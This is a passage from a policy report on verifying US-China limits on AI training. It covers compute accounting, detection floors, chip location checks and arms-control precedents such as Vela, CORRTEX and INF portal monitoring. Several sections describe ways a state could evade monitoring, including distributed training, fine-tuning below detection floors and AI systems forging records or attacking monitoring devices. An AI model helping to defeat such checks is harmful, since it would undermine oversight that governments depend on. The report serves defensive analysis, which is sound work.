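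Whether Daley's cycle defeats this scheme depends largely on what the verified data center sends out. One yes-or-no answer per country each quarter is only four answers a year, which reveal very little. A daily answer for each of 500 clusters is 182,500 a year, and together these might reveal when clusters are busy or broken, even though no single answer contains a secret.

Quarterly answers are often too slow, because 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days (see the previous section). Reducing exposure this way would therefore delay detection, much as Daley predicts. But designers could avoid some of that delay by running the checks every day inside the verified data center and sending a message only when one failed. On most days, the verifier would learn only that the system was working and had found nothing.

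An alarm would still cause trouble, because the verifier would want to know the reason and could request information that the system was supposed to protect. In the previous section's example, a compliant prover had a 70 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Follow-up checks inside the verified data center could resolve many alarms without revealing more information. In this design, reducing false alarms improves both effectiveness and political feasibility.

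Daley's argument is harder to answer for follow-up investigations, for detailed rules about what a model can do, and for evidence that a rival can store. Harack and colleagues' scheme also requires devices that neither side can subvert, which nobody has yet shown to be possible at the necessary scale. They remain doubtful about mobile AI systems such as weapons, and rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of work.

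Technical improvements may not make a mechanism more acceptable if one state expects its lead in AI to become permanent. Daley accepts that advance warning would weaken such a lead, so the leading state would have no incentive to join. The agreement he proposes is plausible only if both sides expect development to continue and neither thinks a small, temporary lead would bring a lasting monopoly. The assessor should include this condition in any conclusion about acceptance and look for evidence of what each government believes.

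### What AI firms have accepted

Governments can compel firms to take part, and Daley's agreement would do so through national law. Firms still affect the result, because they can lobby against the law and their engineers know how the equipment works. An assessor should therefore compare firms' general statements with what they have let others do to their systems.

Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request is evidence that they would support research, but it doesn't commit any company to installing a particular device or showing its records to a foreign government.

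The firms' behaviour towards their own government is more informative. According to Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, and Anthropic's models have undergone classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, runs those tests with the national laboratories. Firms can evidently accept intrusive checks when the subject is narrow and they already deal with the agency doing the testing.

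Their support weakens as the checks broaden. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models with advanced cyber capabilities before release, so that agencies can run classified evaluations. The arrangement is voluntary, but Asia Society expects many companies to resist it, and some fear that it will turn into a licensing system. An international mechanism would probably face stronger objections, since a foreign verifier might pass a firm's methods to competitors. US firms might accept an international check if US law protected their secrets, their competitors faced the same check, and no foreign inspector could see weights or code.

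### China, Nvidia and the location of chips

Chip location checks provide evidence about how governments respond to proposals for a real device. In May 2025, US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require a location-verification mechanism on export-controlled advanced AI chips. Exporters would also have to report chips found in unauthorized locations. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. One of them, Bill Foster, also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

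These proposals were meant to stop smuggling and offered China no way to check American chips. Foster's idea linked a device that reports a chip's location to one that can disable the chip.

In July 2025, the US government said it would let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip it had made less powerful to comply with earlier export controls. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and asked for an explanation and supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and claimed that US experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

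Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post opposing both backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. He argued that both would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit, and distinguished them from optional features that the user controls. By December 2025, Nvidia had built location software that fit this position because customers could choose whether to use it. A treaty would need something stricter, since a state that wanted to hide its chips would leave the software off.

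By November 2026, the argument had moved to other chips and controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese buyers had placed few orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. That month, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. China's commerce ministry objected and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics.

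The small number of H200 orders is weak evidence of how Beijing views location checks, because it has other reasons to favour Chinese chips. The regulator's action in 2025 is better evidence, because the regulator treated possible American tracking as a security risk before any law required tracking. But Beijing may also have found the accusation useful in a trade dispute, so security may not have been its only reason.

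China's reaction leaves open whether it would accept a location check that applied to both countries. The evidence supports two conditionals:

- China would probably refuse a location check if an American company held the keys, only exported chips had to carry it, and Washington could later add a way to disable them.
- China might accept one if the same check covered chips in the United States, a joint body ran the servers, and Chinese engineers could confirm that the device had no shutdown function.

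The second statement is much less certain, because nobody has publicly made China such an offer. Nvidia's likely answer also depends on the shutdown function, given the distinction Reber drew. An assessor should therefore treat a check that only reports location and one that can disable a chip as separate mechanisms, each with its own specification sheet.

### US-China talks at the end of 2026

China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks, so the dialogue has access to senior officials, but it is run by trade negotiators. A verification agreement would also need the security agencies, which have more to lose from inspections.

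Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. In November, Bessent said he also expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

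The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues think verification is especially difficult in this field, and the leaders may have found the agreement easier to accept because it came without inspections.

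The US and Chinese governments planned another round of AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's UDN. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two countries' armed forces were also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cites reports that progress was slow because of differing views within the US administration. Disagreement within one government can stall even a fairly modest agreement.

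None of the commitments the two governments announced between September and November limits AI training or provides for inspections. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A mechanism run by a new international agency would therefore face opposition in Washington that a bilateral one might avoid.

Scholars disagree about how ambitious the next step should be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours a modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Dong wants the two countries to start building verification tools before they trust each other. He says Beijing cannot separate safety tests based on American companies' closed models from those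 companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by safety promises that outsiders cannot check. Jointly designed tests might address both concerns.

On 24 November, Shih and eleven other researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere published their paper on US-China verification. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, but neither government has adopted their proposal. Of the mechanisms already described, inspections would fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs under proof, and network taps or modified chips under infrastructure. Each approach creates a different political problem. Inspectors may see too much, officials may not trust mathematics they cannot follow, and either side may suspect the other's equipment.

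Shih and colleagues also recommend ways of developing mechanisms that both countries would trust. Joint development could reduce suspicion about who made a device, much as joint experiments helped American and Soviet scientists agree on monitoring methods. But it would also let each side's engineers learn the device's weaknesses. The mechanisms in the paper vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues say that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

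The official record at the end of 2026 indicates that both governments would probably accept incident alerts and exchanges about testing methods, as long as these remained voluntary and exposed no model weights or secret sites. It is less certain that they would accept checks on declared training runs. They might do so if both came to see an uncontrolled AI system as a greater danger than a rival's temporary lead, if the checks applied equally to both, and if no information except an alarm left the verified data center. An AI accident that harmed both countries could make the first condition more likely, while a new round of chip restrictions could make equal checks harder to negotiate.

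## How long would it stay useful?

A mechanism that both governments accept, and that works well on its first day, may still be useless two years later. To estimate durability, the assessor takes four steps:

1. List the facts the mechanism relies on. Many of them are already in the conditions line of the specification sheet.
2. Find out how fast each fact is changing.
3. Estimate when the first of them will stop being true. The mechanism's lifetime ends on that date unless someone repairs it.
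4. Ask who could repair it. Engineers may be able to change a setting under the existing terms, a joint commission may have to agree, or the governments may need a new negotiation.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table applies these ratings to compute accounting, which checks that declared work explains all the available chip-hours.

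| Fact that compute accounting relies on | What could end it | Barnett's rating of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model needs more compute than could go unnoticed | Better algorithms | Almost impossible |
| Large training runs need large clusters | Training spread over many sites | Difficult |
| The danger comes from large training runs | Inference scaling and new methods | Almost impossible |
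| The verifier knows where the chips are | New suppliers, smuggling and stockpiles | Difficult |
| The prover cannot defeat the monitoring | Better attacks, including by AI systems | Reversible |
| Both states still allow verification | Withdrawal or expiry | Reversible |

If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could switch the chips off as a last resort and let inspectors confirm that they were off. They would lose the income from those chips, but the agreement could survive. Algorithms offer no similar fallback, because nobody can withdraw one that researchers around the world already know.

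### The lifetime of a detection floor

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. As it improves, an equally capable model takes fewer FLOP to train, and a violation that was once too large to hide becomes possible to hide.

Let *C* be the compute needed to train a dangerous model today, *D* the detection floor, and *g* the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year. After *t* years, the model needs *C*/*g*ᵗ. The floor stops being low enough when *C*/*g*ᵗ = *D*, which gives

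*t* = ln(*C*/*D*) / ln(*g*)

Suppose *C* is 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Let *D* be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the floor calculated earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips with 5 per cent of its work unexplained. The requirement then has to fall 6.25-fold to reach *D*, which takes about 1.7 years if *g* is 3 and about one year if *g* is 6.

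The formula counts from today, so it includes the time needed to build the mechanism. If construction took two years and *g* was 3, a dangerous model would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time the mechanism started operating, and the floor would already be too high.

The floor, *D*, may also rise. If the cluster grows *k*-fold a year and the verifier still cannot explain 5 per cent of the work, *D* grows *k*-fold a year too, and the lifetime becomes ln(*C*/*D*) / (ln *g* + ln *k*). If *k* is 2.3, the growth rate used earlier for Nvidia chips, the lifetime falls from 20 months to about 11 when *g* is 3, and from 12 months to about 8 when *g* is 6.

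Growth in compute also leaves less time to respond to a violation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development when one is six months ahead. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. But both countries keep adding chips, and compute doubles every six months in the example, so two years into the pause the follower would need only 5.7 months.

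The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. These durations depend on assumed national payoffs, and the costs don't account for any secrets that monitoring exposes. But the example shows that an agreement can fail even if its monitoring equipment works as well as before.

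### Estimates of *g*

Ho and colleagues (2024) compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports, they found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *g* about 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

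Newer work mostly gives higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and gives a central estimate of 6× per year, or 9× when it uses only models at the frontier of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pre-training, and gets 16× to 60× per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running open models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates an improvement of about 3× per year, though this measures the efficiency of inference rather than training.

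| Source | *g* | Lifetime of the example floor |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 22 months (38 to 12) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 20 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 (1 to 50) | 12 months (no limit to 6) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 9 (3 to 40) | 10 months (20 to 6) |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | 8 to 5 months |

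The highest figures are the most disputed. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, critics suggested that a few models, including xAI's Grok, drove the result. The author replied that several capability levels that didn't include those models still showed falls of about 16-fold to 26-fold a year. One commenter thought those numbers were reasonable estimates of how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but that they overstated algorithmic progress. Developers can raise a model's score without improving it as much at other work.

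Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that better training data may account for most of the gains. If so, a state could shorten a floor's lifetime by obtaining better data, without inventing a new algorithm.

A cheat may also benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many important improvements help more at larger scales, so they have favoured developers with the most compute. This would matter most for a small covert run and less here, because a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been among the largest in the world in 2024.

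An agreement that capped compute might slow progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. But it adds that a long shortage of compute might lead researchers to find algorithms that make better use of small runs. Past data cannot show which effect would be stronger, because developers' compute grew throughout the period they cover.

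An assessor can use 3 and 6 as working values for *g*, then check whether the conclusion still holds at 10 or more. A mechanism that is worthwhile only if *g* stays below 3 is a poor choice.

### What a lower floor costs

Lowering the floor tenfold would add 2.1 years to the mechanism's lifetime if *g* is 3, and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. But the verifier would need more checks. In the earlier sampling example, finding a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP took 92 checks, and finding one of 10²⁴ FLOP took about 930. If each check wrongly flags an honest record 0.1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 9 to 61 per cent.

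To last *T* years, the mechanism needs a floor of *C*/*g*ᵀ. In the example, lasting five years requires a floor of 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP if *g* is 3, so the verifier could leave unexplained the work of only about 130 of the 100,000 chips. If *g* is 6, it could leave unexplained the work of only four. No method described so far comes close to that accuracy.

A lower floor also brings smaller and more sensitive sites into the regime. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring could reach military data centers and perhaps consumer hardware. They say re-running part of the prover's work could be quite invasive, and security cameras much less so. The verifier may therefore need the most intrusive methods at the sites where states are least willing to allow them.

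The alternative is to reduce *g*. If research limits reduced it from 6 to 1.5, the example floor would last four and a half years instead of one. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Verifiers could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if several disappeared to join a secret project.

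However, researchers could move to countries that refuse to take part, and AI systems may learn to do the research themselves. Research limits would also need to be combined with compute limits. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would be ineffective.

### Training across many sites

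Distributed training divides one run among several data centers. Scher and Thiergart consider a run on 100,000 H100s, split among 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. They think a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford the run, even if splitting it made it 30 per cent more expensive.

This shortens the useful life of any mechanism that relies on detecting large buildings. According to the earlier analysis, satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, so each of the 20 sites could already go undetected. A run at a single site would stay detectable for longer, but Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. If *g* is 3, the power needed for a given violation falls 4.8-fold a year, from 100 megawatts to 10 in about 18 months.

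Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could also look for the data transfers that distributed training produces, though a skilled adversary might disguise them.

Splitting a large run into many small jobs can make it easier to detect inside monitored data centers. Harack and colleagues note that random checks of small jobs could catch such a run. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 jobs, and the verifier checks 1 per cent of all jobs and always recognises a piece of the run. The chance of missing every piece is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. These checks can remain useful as distributed training improves, as long as the verifier knows about the data centers involved.

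### From pre-training to reinforcement learning and inference

In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Developers can also improve results after training by letting the model work longer on each problem, which is called inference scaling. Reinforcement learning and inference scaling both shift compute away from pre-training, the stage that many proposed limits measure.

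Ansari describes two other ways around a training limit. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. This takes much less compute than building an equally capable model from scratch. The other is fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model and typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train, fine-tuning would typically take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the floor in the example would be at least 16 times too high to detect it.

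Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the model produces its attempts through inference. A bandwidth limit that lets a pod answer customers' questions would also let it produce attempts, and the periodic fast connection could bring in updated weights. A rule that counted all the compute behind a model, including these attempts, would stay useful longer than one limited to pre-training. But the verifier would then have to inspect a pod's work more closely to tell whether it was serving customers or producing attempts for training.

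Inference scaling may be less of a threat to compute accounting. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a lot of inference, developers may be able to produce them only on large clusters that are already monitored.

Training limits would stop being useful much more suddenly if a dangerous model were released. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, so anyone could store a copy on an ordinary disk, and no state could prove that it had deleted every copy. The lifetime formula doesn't cover this case, so an assessor should list it separately as an event that could happen at any time.

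### New chips and new suppliers

A rule about "AI chips" has to define them, and manufacturers can design products to fall outside the definition. Harack and colleagues recount that Nvidia built several new chips for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports to China. According to Scher and Thiergart, the US government has already had to revise the criteria it uses to identify advanced chips.

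A change of supplier can be just as damaging. A mechanism built into Nvidia's firmware will not cover Huawei's chips unless Huawei adds an equivalent, and China is trying to rely more on its own chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, all with the mechanism, and its stock grows 2.3-fold in a year. If half of the new chips come from suppliers that leave the mechanism out, 65,000 chips lack it by the end of the year. They could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 45 days.

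Network taps and sensors should be less vulnerable to this because, as Baker and colleagues note, some could be fitted to existing chips. They would still need updating, since a verifier can learn little from a power meter's readings until it knows how much energy each new chip uses for a given job.

Secret chip production is a slower threat because, according to Barnett, new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Stockpiling could undermine a mechanism sooner, because states that expect an agreement might buy chips and hide them before it begins.

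### AI systems that attack or forge evidence

A capable AI system could search a device's software for flaws or help produce false records that pass inspection. Baker and colleagues list one such weakness as an unsolved research problem: a verifier that re-runs only part of the declared work needs tests for code and data that the prover designed to fool it.

It is hard to predict when this pressure will take effect, because defenders can use similar systems to find and repair the same flaws. The outcome may depend on how quickly each side can act. A software flaw may take days to fix, while a flaw in the permanent circuits of a million chips could last until the chips are replaced.

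The assessor can sort the evidence by what a forger would need. Written logs are the easiest to forge because they only have to look plausible. To forge a signed record, the prover must steal a key or compromise the signing device. A location check based on signal travel time also depends on a secret key, but no AI system can make a signal travel faster than light. Chips that inspectors have counted and tested in person are even harder to fake, though the alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case show that counting alone is not enough.

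Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Relying on this safeguard for the systems that pose the greatest threat would therefore be unwise.

### When the agreement ends first

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty entered into force in 1988. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban on missiles continued. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile, relying on its own intelligence. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

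The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The remaining members could continue their flights, but the United States and Russia, which both still had satellites, could no longer use the treaty to observe each other.

New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lost its verification in stages. The two countries stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, which ended the regular exchange of data, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A separate 1988 agreement, which requires the two countries to notify each other of missile launches, did not expire with it.

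Satellites and other intelligence outlived all three treaties because they didn't need the other side's consent. The launch notifications required consent but also survived, because they had their own legal basis. Inspections were the least durable and stopped years before the INF Treaty and New START ended.

An assessor can therefore judge each part of an AI mechanism by what would happen to it if a state withdrew. Satellites would keep working, but inspectors would have to leave. The prover would control any devices inside its data centers, and Harack and colleagues warn that a departing state might seize any equipment on its territory. The verifier would keep its last inventory of chips, but if the country's compute grew 2.3-fold a year, those chips would make up less than half of it a year later.

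The INF Treaty lasted 31 years and New START lasted 15, much longer than the one or two years that the formula gives for the example floor. Even if an AI agreement were less stable than either treaty, a mechanism with a fixed floor could easily become obsolete while both governments still supported it.

### Designing for four pessimistic assumptions

Harack and colleagues assume that the worst has already happened and ask what would still work, rather than estimating when each fact will fail. Their four assumptions are efficient distributed training, rapid algorithmic progress, secret use of AI by armed forces and intelligence agencies, and treaties that cover even this secret use.

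A mechanism built on overly pessimistic assumptions will still work, though it will have cost more than necessary, but designers who wrongly assume slow progress may have no time to start again. Harack and colleagues also have evidence for their technical assumptions. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, and algorithms had improved quickly for years.

Each assumption makes the regime more expensive or more intrusive. If distributed training works well, small data centers need monitoring too. If algorithms improve quickly, older chips may need monitoring as well as the few million most advanced ones, and eventually powerful gaming chips may too. Covering secret work requires the confidential checking described earlier.

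States may decide that full coverage costs too much. Harack and colleagues imagine a system that works perfectly but covers only 80 per cent of a country's hardware, and leave negotiators to judge whether the other 20 per cent matters. In a country with 100,000 chips, the 20,000 uncovered chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. An assessor should give negotiators an estimate like this along with the percentage.

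Rating a mechanism twice, once under present conditions and once under the four assumptions, is useful because it shows how much more cost and access a durable design requires. Some states will refuse these extra demands at first, so a design that costs less and requires less access may still be the better choice if the parties can strengthen it later.

### Designs that last longer

If the rules can be updated, the parties can strengthen a mechanism without reopening the whole agreement. New START had a joint commission that could change technical details without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. An AI agreement could let a similar body change chip definitions, sampling rates and the size of cluster that needs monitoring.

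The parties could also agree on changes in advance. For example, the compute limit could fall to a third of its previous value each year unless both sides voted to keep it. If they deadlocked, the limit would tighten instead of becoming obsolete. The verifier would still need a detection floor below the new limit.

Harack and colleagues describe ways to phase in a verification mechanism. A state could first hand over a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a record without revealing them, and disclose the record itself after a delay that shrinks over the years. The agreement could also exempt a few sensitive sites at first and reduce their number later. Both methods may make a mechanism easier to accept, but they leave it weakest at the beginning.

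Scheduled reviews have to come early enough for the parties to act on them. If a floor will last 12 months and improving it takes nine, the parties must decide within three, so an annual review would be too late. The agreement could also require an immediate review after certain events, such as a new estimate of *g* or a successful attack on a monitoring device.

Spare capacity gives the parties more time to decide. If a hidden run shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, finding it takes about *g* times as many checks each year. If *g* is 3, the 92 checks in the earlier example would become 276 after one year and 828 after two. A verifier that began with nine times the checking capacity it needed could keep up for two years without installing anything. Extra checks would not correct a power meter that always reads too low, so the spare capacity has to include a second way of measuring.

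Independent layers also give engineers time to repair a mechanism that fails. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of evading one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of evading the other. If a new attack defeated the first mechanism completely, the second would still catch 95 per cent of violations.

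## What arms control and earlier AI proposals can teach

Most AI verification mechanisms have never been used between states, so an assessor has to rely on evidence from older kinds of verification. Nuclear arms control has the longest record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required verification. In a record that long, an assessor can find a precedent for almost any conclusion. For example, missile inspections began within months of a treaty, while scientists have studied warhead checks for decades without any treaty using them routinely. The assessor therefore needs to decide how to choose precedents before looking at how they turned out.

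### Choosing the comparison

A good precedent does the same job as the proposed mechanism, even if the technology is completely different.

| Job | Precedent in arms control | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting declared objects | Comparing missiles with a declared list | Comparing chips with an inventory |
| Measuring a declared event against a limit | Measuring the force of a nuclear test | Measuring the FLOP of a declared training run |
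| Proving absence | Listening for secret tests, looking for secret nuclear sites | Looking for undeclared clusters |
| Checking secret contents | Confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead | Confirming what a job did without seeing code or weights |

Some mechanisms need two precedents because they perform two tasks. A chip registry counts objects, but the alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case show that it also has to establish what is inside each server.

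The assessor then lists the differences that matter and notes whether each one raises or lowers the estimate. Detection should be harder for AI, because a developer can hide a training run among ordinary work, while a nuclear explosion unavoidably shakes the ground. An AI mechanism also has less time to mature, because the compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year, while the explosive force that matters to a military planner changes slowly. Baker added in 2023 that states would probably accept less cost and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority, but he expected the difference to shrink if the risks became more pressing.

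Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of three purposes: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting US and Russian arsenals, and banning nuclear tests. That record can't include violations that nobody discovered. Weaker systems came before all three, and some of them missed major violations. Any AI mechanism would be a first version, so an assessor who studies only the later nuclear systems will expect too much of it.

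### Project Vela and the earthquakes

Project Vela was a US research programme to detect nuclear explosions in other countries. The hardest part was telling a small underground test from an earthquake.

When experts first judged whether underground nuclear tests could be detected, they had data from only one contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes what followed. In April 1958 a US panel concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions down to one or two kilotons. The physicist Edward Teller objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and disagreed about how many stations a worldwide network needed. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control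 posts, while two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations.

The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land-based posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at about 20 a year and American experts at about 100.

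Further US tests in October 1958 then suggested that earthquakes as strong as a given explosion were perhaps 10 to 15 times as common as the experts had thought. If the same share of earthquakes had stayed unexplained, the number of inspections would have risen from 20–100 a year to 200–1,500. The conference had agreed on a design with an error that large because one explosion could not show how the method would perform in general. AI mechanisms that researchers have tested on only one chip or cluster may contain similar errors.

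The Defense Department started Vela in September 1959. By 1970 the United States had spent $202 million (roughly $2 billion in today's money) on seismology, much of it on building and running arrays of instruments, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Before Vela, seismologists worked mostly from paper records that rarely left the institution that owned them. Vela gave observatories around the world the same modern instrument, installing the first in 1961 and 52 within about a year. *Seismograph diplomacy* reports that the United States presented this network to its hosts as basic science, without disclosing its full surveillance purpose. An AI verifier that concealed the full purpose of its sensors would have trouble gaining trust later.

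By the late 1960s, after eight to ten years of work, seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963. They did this without the worldwide network proposed in Geneva, which Richards and Zavales estimate would have made monitoring about ten times better than the United States had asked for.

Seismic monitoring of underground nuclear tests became good enough too late for the negotiations on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because governments thought seismology was inadequate, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. A mechanism that is ready five years after the talks can still help a later agreement, but the assessor should rate it as unavailable for the one being negotiated.

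### Measuring a test on the other side's site

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union didn't ratify it until 1990, because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Seismic estimates depended on the rock at the test site, which foreign scientists couldn't examine.

The United States wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the force of the explosion. According to an October 1988 paper in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, the United States insisted on using CORRTEX for every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. In a 1988 statement in the Reagan Library, the White House said the United States hoped an experiment would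 give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX as routine.

Both governments agreed to the experiment in December 1987. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. Each side used its own equipment alongside its host's. *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Pregenzer and Dreicer, 2009) reproduces a newspaper report that describes the Soviet team lowering its cables into a shaft 36 feet from the one that held the American device. The treaty was ratified in 1990.

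CORRTEX already existed, so the nine months between the agreement and the second test are a poor guide to how long it takes to invent something new. Nobody had yet shown that CORRTEX would work on a rival's site under terms the rival would accept. A power meter that has worked only in its designer's laboratory might be in the same position. To test it, two governments could each run a training job of known size and let the other side measure it.

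It is harder to say how much the experiment itself contributed. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says the confidence that scientists built at the two sites made ratification possible, and Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the personal contact mattered more than the measuring techniques. But it also describes the experiment as a product of the thaw that began when Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. A less elaborate experiment might have been enough for ratification once relations had improved, and the same experiment might have achieved nothing in 1980.

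### Watching a factory gate

The INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, let the United States and the Soviet Union each station up to 30 inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's factories. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that neither country had accepted anything like this at a weapons plant before.

In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies*, Toivanen (2017) finds that researchers had developed the treaty's verification approaches before negotiators raised the subject. The work had an important effect, but "only after a period of latency", when politics had changed. Sandia National Laboratories had designed a system for monitoring a factory's perimeter and exits, and had a test facility for it on an air force base in New Mexico.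 In April 1988 a Soviet delegation went to Albuquerque to see a full-scale model.

Finishing the equipment took longer. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The United States planned to do this with CargoScan, a machine that X-rays missiles inside their containers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the monitoring equipment was still in research, development and acquisition in January 1988, a month after the treaty was signed.

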